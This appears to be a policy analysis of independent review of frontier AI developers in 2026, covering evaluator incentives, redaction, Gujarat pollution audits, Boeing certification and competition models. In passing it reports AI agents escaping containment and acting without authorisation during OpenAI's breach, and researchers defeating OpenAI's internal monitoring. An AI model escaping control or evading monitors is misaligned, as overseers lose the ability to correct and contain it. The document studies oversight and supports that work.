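OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

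### What the investigation could change

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another breach. The investigators also couldn't examine how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. They couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from accessing.

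OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, two days after the investigators published their report. The restart was the most important decision still open, and the investigators had finished in time to advise on it, but the limits in the agreement kept them from assessing whether the new safeguards were good enough.

Outsiders did test one of those safeguards, OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat it and had found several new vulnerabilities. By then the large run had been under way for almost eight weeks. If the vulnerabilities already existed in August, the same exercise before the restart could have given OpenAI time to fix them first.

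The investigation improved OpenAI's understanding of the breach, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. In the clearest example, the investigators asked for more transcripts and OpenAI decided not to collect them. The investigators then showed how incomplete the first set was, and OpenAI confirmed the result and supplied more. The public can follow this exchange because the investigators published the dates of their drafts, their proposals and OpenAI's replies. No comparable record exists for any of the pauses in the table.

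### Pressure from Congress

Two senators also put pressure on OpenAI before its September decisions. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company to list, by 24 September, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He also asked, with the same deadline, whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

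OpenAI announced its second pause by 25 September, a day after Blumenthal's deadline. News of the cancelled release came three days before Hawley's deadline. From the dates alone, Congress might appear to have forced both decisions.

The letters probably affected what OpenAI disclosed more than what it paused. They asked for information, and a company that must list its incidents for a senator has a strong reason to publish the embarrassing ones first. The model's escape on 20 September is enough to explain the pause. Political attention may also have made executives less willing to take another risk, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate that effect from the shock of the escape.

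### Harm that never happened

The 2026 record may make outside review look less useful than it was, because the public hears about the cases in which prevention failed. If a reviewer persuades a company to fix a test before anything escapes, there is no breach to investigate and perhaps no pause to announce.

Counting incidents won't easily solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident every year, and that good outside review would cut this to 10 percent. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of a year with no incidents is

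without review: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

with review: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A quiet year is therefore only about 1.8 times as likely with good review as without it. Even five quiet years in a row would be only about 19 times as likely, and by then the models would be so different that the comparison might mean little.

Review can also increase the number of known incidents. METR documented dozens of cases in its May report because it looked for them. OpenAI found more misbehaviour in old training runs when it searched them after the breach. A company that invites reviewers could appear more dangerous than one that doesn't, simply because it finds more of its own failures.

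Companies may also have reasons not to credit a reviewer. A company that admits an outsider found a serious fault also admits that its own staff missed it, which could help someone who is suing. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the reviewer from correcting the company's account. Smaller pauses can also stay hidden. OpenAI's halt to some evaluations in early July became public only because the breach that followed led to two detailed reports.

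### Records that would show influence

The most useful record would be a decision the company wrote down before hearing from the reviewer. For example, Monday's minutes might show that managers planned to start a training run on Friday with the existing monitoring. If the reviewer reported a fault on Wednesday and managers postponed the run on Thursday, it would be reasonable to give the reviewer much of the credit. The record should also list other events that week, since an incident on Tuesday could explain the same delay.

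Reviewers need their own log of what they reported, to whom and when. Without one, a company could claim it had already found the fault, or a reviewer could take credit for a fix that was already under way. Dated drafts of risk reports and safety cases would show which passages changed after the reviewer commented. An independent archive could keep both sets of records and publish them after any commercial secrets in them had lost their value.

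OpenAI's Control Room makes an even better test possible. Before approving safety cases for research jobs, the company could send a random selection to an outside reviewer, then compare how often its staff changed the safeguards in reviewed and unreviewed cases. This would resemble Olken's experiment with road audits in Indonesia. Changes to plans are much more common than disasters, so the test might produce useful results within months. A change isn't always an improvement, so independent experts would have to judge a sample without knowing which cases outsiders had reviewed.

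Companies could also count near misses. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious type of monitoring alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Comparing the number of genuine alerts per thousand runs before and after a reviewer's recommendation would measure the recommendation's effect better than counting public breaches. The company would have to keep its monitoring unchanged during the comparison, because better detection could raise the number of alerts even if behaviour had not worsened.

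Outsiders mostly depend on the companies to release such records. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some internal records public sooner. Records from 5 to 7 July would be the most revealing, because they could show what the people who approved the restart knew about the May warnings.

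## Who chooses and pays the reviewer, and what the reviewer may publish

Nearly all outside reviews of AI developers have been voluntary. The developer picked the reviewer, decided what the reviewer could see, and could choose not to invite the reviewer back. Even an honest reviewer can write a milder report when it will need the developer's cooperation again.

### How dependence softens a review

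A developer's choice of evaluator can make a review more lenient before it starts. Suppose five honest evaluators differ in how much evidence they require before they call a system safe. If the developer chooses the one who requires the least, the public gets a lenient review even though nobody has distorted a finding. The other four also learn that developers hire lenient evaluators.

An evaluator that finds a serious fault then has to decide how bluntly to describe it. A blunt report may improve its reputation with the public, which is worth some amount *R*. But it also raises the chance of losing the developer's future invitations by *q*, and those invitations are worth *V*. An evaluator that considers only its own interests will soften the report when

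*q* × *V* > *R*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consulting firm earns $2 million from a review and expects $100 million from other work for the same developer. If a blunt report raises the chance of losing both by 10 percentage points, the firm's expected loss from writing it is $10.2 million. Doing the review for free would reduce that loss by only $200,000.

*V* can include access to models as well as money. An evaluator that studies unreleased models can get them only from the companies that make them, so it may value access more than any fee.

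The developer's right to redact the report applies at the end of the process, but it can affect earlier steps. An evaluator that expects to lose an argument over a passage may leave the passage out of the draft and save its bargaining power for something more important.

### An evaluator that refuses the money

METR still depends on the developers it reviews, even though they don't pay it. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier AI. It relies mainly on donations and declines money from frontier AI companies and their employees.

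METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill the use of their models. NPR reports that METR has disclosed a conflict of interest, because free use of the companies' products and its work with non-public models both give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

In its review of four companies in early 2026, METR admitted that its relationships had affected its judgement calls. The companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims. METR mentioned a redaction in the public report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it concedes was a subjective decision. Readers therefore can't tell how much supporting evidence the companies removed.

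In response to feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters reports. They stood by their findings, but admitted that while drafting and redacting the report they had considered that it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

An evaluator that cared only about safety might also soften its criticism, because a harsh report could lead companies to investigate their next accident alone, leaving the public knowing less. Funding the evaluator through donations wouldn't remove this concern.

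### Changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing how reviewers are chosen and paid can make them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports the readings to the factory and the regulator.

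In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 of these factories, most of them textile plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half to a new system, and the rest kept the existing one.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
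| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent without warning |
| Whether accuracy affected pay | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29 percent | About 6 percent |

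Near the end of the experiment, the engineering colleges also took readings at factories in the existing system, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty between the two groups. Under the existing system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's audits under each system. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

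The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that soot and dust from boiler chimneys averaged above 250 parts per million under the existing system and below 200 under the new one. The lower average was still above the legal limit of 150.

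The experiment tested the changes only together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, a factory could pay its auditor a bribe on top of the fixed fee. Rechecks would be less effective if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors could win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory work. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the existing system had probably skipped some measurements.

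The new system cost roughly $580 more per factory per year, including $180 for rechecks. The researchers tentatively valued the reduced pollution at $7,275 per factory, but could not rule out that the reform brought no net benefit.

Most AI reviews lack two conditions that were present in Gujarat. The regulator there could fine or close a polluting factory, so the owner had a reason to respond to an honest report. The colleges could also repeat a reading with the same instruments. Two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree, as OpenAI and AISI did over Astra, so a recheck would have to examine how the first team worked as well as what it found.

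### Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

American aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when reviewers have excellent access to a company but depend on it for their salaries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, the company paid these employees and controlled their careers.

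Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor was giving it false data.

The U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its final report (2020) that having Boeing employees represent the FAA created inherent conflicts of interest. It documented several cases in which these representatives failed to represent the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded had perceived potential "undue pressure". The representatives knew the aircraft and its designers far better than a visiting inspector could, but they worked for managers who had a schedule to meet.

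This arrangement alone does not explain the crashes. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so the agency's own staff were also working with bad information. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. Putting the reviewers on the government's payroll would have helped only if their managers had been willing to support them.

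Congress kept the system in December 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and barred companies from interfering with their work. In OpenAI's pilots, by contrast, the company often approves the people who will review it.

### An evaluator that also sells the product

Accenture's other business with Anthropic probably matters more than the fee Anthropic pays Accenture's Faculty unit for evaluations. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and help large companies adopt it. The two firms also planned to jointly invest in a Claude centre inside Accenture, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Anthropic's coding tool.

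If Faculty found a dangerous fault in Claude, other parts of Accenture might have to explain it to clients they had just persuaded to buy the model. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address this potential conflict. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture referred it to the press releases and Anthropic did not reply.

Accenture does have something to lose by being lenient, since a failure that Faculty missed would embarrass it in front of the same clients. It also has enough other customers to survive losing Anthropic. These are advantages over a small firm with one client, but they would be more reassuring if Accenture disclosed how much it earns from Claude and kept the people who sell Claude away from the evaluation.

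A possible takeover can also create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator whose shareholders might one day sell to the developer has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four November assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, another source said, Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

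Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

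The final terms largely match these replies. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms protect an evaluator's conclusions better than its evidence. A company that can't change the sentence "the monitoring was inadequate" may still be able to remove the test results that would convince a sceptical reader. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a reading because they had access to the factory. Once a developer has redacted the main evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's study of research speed, only someone with similar inside access can check the evaluator's work in that way.

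The companies' fear of leaks to competitors is reasonable. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. The first measure could make it hard for a worried engineer to speak privately to the team. The second would reduce the already small number of evaluators available to each company.

A neutral referee, such as a judge or government official with the right security arrangements, could settle disputes about redactions more fairly by reading the disputed passage and deciding whether publishing it would reveal a genuine secret. This would take some time and require the company to show the passage to one more person, but the company would no longer decide whether the passage is secret or only embarrassing.

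### The evaluators' minimum conditions

In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out the minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Reuters reports that the letter calls for independent control over findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

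Accenture would not meet that last condition. The non-profit evaluators have an interest in the rule because it would favour them over a large competitor, but the same principle is common in other fields. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, for example, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

The letter also sets a standard that some of its supporters' own field has not met. METR took no payment for assessing Claude Opus 5.5 and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic had a chance to review and edit that text first. Tom's Guide learned this from METR's disclosure. Readers can take such edits into account only if the evaluator mentions them, and would learn more if the evaluator also published the draft it had sent to the company, with any real secrets removed.

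### The employees OpenAI dismissed

Protection from retaliation matters for employees too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

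Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. The three researchers' open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

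OpenAI gives a different account in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the researchers that monitoring is important, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

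The public evidence can't settle this dispute. OpenAI has not described the violations, perhaps for legitimate legal or privacy reasons, so the researchers can't easily rebut the charge. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something useful.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job may decide to avoid METR altogether. That could reduce METR's access in practice, even if its contract stayed the same.

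Before the work begins, a developer could reduce this fear by agreeing with the evaluator on a written list of what staff may discuss. An employee accused of breaking the rules could appeal to someone outside the management chain. Companies could still dismiss people who sold secrets or gave them to a competitor.

### Small evaluators and very large developers

CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

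Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests for AI models, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors expect a return, and the developers are obvious customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unflattering report has to wonder whether its business will dry up.

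Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. METR refuses payment, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as reviewers do in established industries. Paid work could support a much larger field, and it would stop some of the world's richest companies from getting expert safety work at donors' expense.

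The Gujarat experiment supports part of each position. Auditors did better work when they earned more, but the factories they audited no longer paid them. A well-paid evaluator can remain fairly independent if the developer can't set the fee, withhold it or give the next contract to someone else.

Donors who fund the study of catastrophic AI risk tend to be worried about it, so an evaluator that relies on them could feel some pressure to produce alarming results. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, so it depends less on any one of them. Publishing the evidence also helps, because critics can check whether METR has exaggerated.

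### Taking the choice away from the developer

Under random assignment, developers can't choose their evaluators, so evaluators gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment is also easy to run, and Duflo and colleagues noted that Gujarat's regulator could make the draw in Microsoft Excel.

Assigning reviewers at random is harder for AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they have different skills, so it would make little sense to send SecureBio's biologists to examine the software that monitors a training run. If five developers each needed a different general evaluator and only six were qualified, the draw would leave one out and decide which developer each of the others reviewed.

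A regulator could start with simpler work that more firms can do, such as checking whether a company met its own deadlines or kept its monitoring switched on. Randomly assigning evaluators would still leave the developer in control of what they saw and could publish, unless the rules also covered access and publication.

A regulator could instead appoint evaluators for their skills, as the European Commission already can under the AI Act. The government would have to pay salaries that can compete with the developers' to hire people who know enough to choose well. The evaluator would also come to depend on the regulator. An official could choose a lenient evaluator to avoid conflict, or a harsh one to embarrass a particular company. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would make that harder.

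The proposed FRONTIER Act takes a weaker approach, because the government would license verifiers but developers would hire them. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft language for the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. Licensing could exclude incompetent firms, but factories in Gujarat could still shop for a lenient auditor even though auditors there had government certificates. California's new register of AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in September, doesn't by itself change who picks the auditor either.

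### Changing who pays

If developers had to pay fees into a shared pool, none could punish an evaluator by withholding payment. The fees needn't be high. If five developers paid an average of $20 million each, the pool would collect $100 million a year, more than METR raised in its record six months. Lawmakers could base each developer's share on its spending on computing power, so that one with few customers would still pay.

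The fees would have to be compulsory because a company could otherwise threaten to leave the pool after a bad report. Someone other than the developers would also have to decide who received the money. Even then, evaluators would still need the company to give them access to its model.

The open letter's ban on other business would deal with the largest financial conflicts, as the consulting firm example suggests. But it would also exclude some of the largest potential reviewers. Accenture can supply far more people than METR can, and most large consulting firms probably either sell AI systems or want to. A narrower ban would let such a firm evaluate developers whose products it doesn't sell.

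The ban would also need to last for some time after the review, since an evaluator might be lenient with a developer hoping to win a contract the following year. It should cover takeover talks for the same reason. Even with the ban, the evaluator would still depend on the developer for its fee and for access.

### Rotation and liability

Rotation makes a developer change evaluators every few years, before the two become too friendly. Gujarat had already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same factory, yet false reports were common. A lenient auditor who had to leave one factory could find work at another, so rotation broke up individual relationships but auditors still had a financial reason to be lenient.

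Rotation has more promise when combined with assignment by an outsider, because the departing evaluator then has no reason to please its next client. The next team would also provide a crude recheck of its predecessor's work. However, each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Developers would also have to reveal their secrets to a steady stream of people, and would probably demand a long gap before an evaluator could work for a competitor. In 2002, Congress considered compulsory rotation for corporate auditors but did not adopt it, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

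Liability would punish an evaluator for a false report. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, since it could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate and cancel its reports on other factories. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so an auditor who invented a reading was unlikely to be caught. In the inspection model, the penalty *S* was large but the chance of detection *d* was close to zero. For liability to deter false reports, random rechecks would have to be in place first.

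Even with rechecks, liability suits some statements better than others. A court can decide whether an evaluator ran the test it described, but would struggle to decide whether "the risk is very low" was false or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. If honest mistakes could ruin evaluators, they would buy insurance, fill their reports with disclaimers and avoid the most important questions. A small non-profit couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe anyway. The law should therefore penalise evaluators who invent evidence or conceal conflicts of interest, and protect those who explain their methods and turn out to be wrong.

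The Boeing settlement suggests that developers also need to face a penalty if they knowingly mislead an evaluator. Even an honest evaluator will reach the wrong conclusion if the developer gives it false records or hides an important test. The fine could be the same as for misleading a regulator.

None of these remedies gives evaluators access to a developer, and all of them work better if the law requires developers to admit qualified evaluators, show them specified records and models, and let staff speak to them privately. Developers would have to devote substantial staff time and security work to these reviews, and a careless employee of the evaluator could leak their secrets. But evaluators could publish unwelcome findings without worrying that the company would then refuse outside review.

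## How competition and the cost of delay weaken outside review

Even if lawmakers adopted every remedy for biased reviewers, a developer might accept a reviewer's finding and release the model anyway. Suppose a well-paid evaluator with full access finds that a new model needs four more weeks of work on its monitoring. If the developer waits, a rival could spend those weeks signing up customers or training its next model.

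In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

### A game with two developers

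In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented example below applies this to outside review.

In a hypothetical case, reviewers have found a serious fault in each of two developers' new models. Fixing its fault would cost a developer $100 million, including the cost of launching late. If only one developer fixes its fault, $400 million of business moves to the other. Every unfixed fault costs each company an expected $300 million, because an accident at either one would frighten customers and bring new restrictions on both.

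| Gain or loss, $ millions | B fixes its fault | B ignores the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes its fault | A −100, B −100 | A −800, B +100 |
| A ignores the reviewer | A +100, B −800 | A −600, B −600 |

If B fixes its fault, A gains $100 million by ignoring the reviewer and loses $100 million by fixing its own fault. If B ignores the reviewer, A loses $600 million by also ignoring the reviewer and $800 million by fixing its fault. A therefore does better by ignoring the reviewer in both cases, and so does B. As a result, both ignore the reviewer and lose $600 million each, although they would have lost only $100 million each if both had fixed their faults.

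Let *f* be the cost of the fix, *m* the value of the business that moves, and *h* the expected loss to each company from one unfixed fault. A developer gains by ignoring the reviewer if *f* + *m* > *h*. If 2*h* > *f*, both developers are better off when both comply than when both ignore the reviewer. The dilemma exists when both conditions hold, as they do here (500 > 300 and 600 > 100).

A good reviewer can still change the outcome by convincing a developer that *h* is larger than it thought. If *h* were above $500 million, each developer would fix its fault whatever the other did. Otherwise, something outside the review has to change the payoffs. A developer gains $200 million by ignoring the reviewer (*f* + *m* − *h*), so an expected penalty above that amount for doing so would be enough.

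A shared rule can work without a large penalty. If the law makes both developers wait four weeks, neither can take the other's customers during the wait, so *m*, the cost of losing customers to a rival, falls to zero. Each developer then fixes the fault, because the fix costs $100 million and the expected loss from leaving the fault in place is $300 million.

The developers could also each agree to comply as long as the other does, but each would need a way to check that the other is complying. Suppose B secretly breaks the agreement, and A has a probability *v* of finding out early enough to launch at the same time. B's expected payoff is then 100 × (1 − *v*) − 600 × *v*, compared with −100 if it complies. Cheating stops being worthwhile when *v* reaches 2/7, or about 29 percent, so with these numbers even fairly unreliable verification would be enough.

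Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A government role would also help because competitors that privately agree to delay their products may break antitrust law.

A shared rule is less effective if it leaves out an important competitor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the example, both developers would still comply as long as each expected to lose less than $200 million to companies outside the rule. The objection about China therefore depends both on whether China would wait and on how much business would move during a delay of a few weeks. Military competition is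 harder to measure in dollars.

### Can a developer slow down alone?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The pauses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 partly support him, since none of the three waited for its rivals to pause. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). In the game, a company pauses or delays when it thinks going ahead would leave it worse off than waiting. A recent accident makes this much easier to believe than a reviewer's warning does.

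These delays didn't visibly hurt sales. OpenAI paused some training in August and September, yet its revenue that quarter was nearly 50 percent higher than in the previous quarter. Anthropic's rose by about 47 percent. However, a pause in training mostly affects sales months later, when the next model arrives late, so the full effect may not have appeared yet.

A developer can probably slow down alone for a few weeks, which is long enough to fix most of the faults that reviewers have found so far. Slowing down alone for six months would be much harder.

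### A week of revenue and the largest fines

The threat of a fine may not change the mind of a developer with very high revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, or $760 million a week, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, and quarterly figures are usually unaudited. Annual "run rates", which multiply revenue from a recent month or quarter, are even less certain because they assume that sales will continue at the same pace.

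The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which makes it small relative to current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, so the maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

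| Maximum fine for Anthropic | Amount | Equivalent revenue at the third-quarter pace | Break-even loss from a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours | 2.7% of revenue |
| EU, in 2027 (estimate) | $1.5 billion | 8 days | 29% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | 0.06% |
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 8 minutes | 0.02% |

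The last column assumes the developer would certainly be caught and fined the maximum. For example, if a four-week delay cost Anthropic more than 0.02 percent of its revenue for those weeks, paying one California fine would be cheaper than waiting.

A delay would cost a developer only part of its revenue, because customers can keep using the existing models, but outsiders don't know how much. If the share were 5 percent, a four-week delay would cost Anthropic about $260 million. In the inspection model, the 2027 EU fine would then deter the company if the chance of being fined were above roughly 17 percent. The 2026 fine would be too small to deter it even if it were certain, and so would a single fine in California or New York.

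The lost revenue would also hurt profits more than it might seem, because Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it. It has committed to $69.8 billion of purchases and leases over 12 months, or about $1.3 billion a week, as much as it was earning. But about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude, so they can cut their spending quickly.

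A month's delay would weaken Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, but it would not put the company in danger of running out of money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock market listing in November raised tens of billions more.

A developer can lose more than a single fine. A regulator might find several violations, the EU can take a model off the market, and a public finding of wrongdoing could drive customers away. Still, the state fines are probably too small to affect a large developer's launch date. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the fine on revenue from the model released in breach of the rules, so that the penalty would grow with the developer's gain.

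The proposed FRONTIER Act would fine developers $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, which is only about 5 percent of what Anthropic earns in a day. The bill's threat of criminal prosecution would probably worry executives more.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Competition can also change the standard a reviewer applies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

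The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, a refusal from ChatGPT may drive customers away from OpenAI without making anyone much safer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, told *Fortune* that the changes showed OpenAI's decisions were driven by competitive pressure rather than safety.

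The conditions limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but the least careful developer could still lower everyone's standards. If each company needs only to be somewhat safer than the worst, one bad release gives the others a reason to relax their standards. The clause also makes outside review harder, because a reviewer who finds OpenAI's safeguards weaker than before would have to judge whether a rival's are weaker still, probably without access to the rival's systems.

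Anthropic loosened a more important promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy replaced the pledge with more transparency, including regular risk reports and some outside review.

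Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but worried that danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm. The change also limits what METR can achieve as a reviewer. A finding that safeguards were inadequate would have given Anthropic a reason to stop under the old policy, but now Anthropic could agree with the finding and continue because it isn't far enough ahead of its competitors.

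Anthropic's recent statements are mixed. In October, it published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes this to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

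On the day Anthropic listed its shares, however, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

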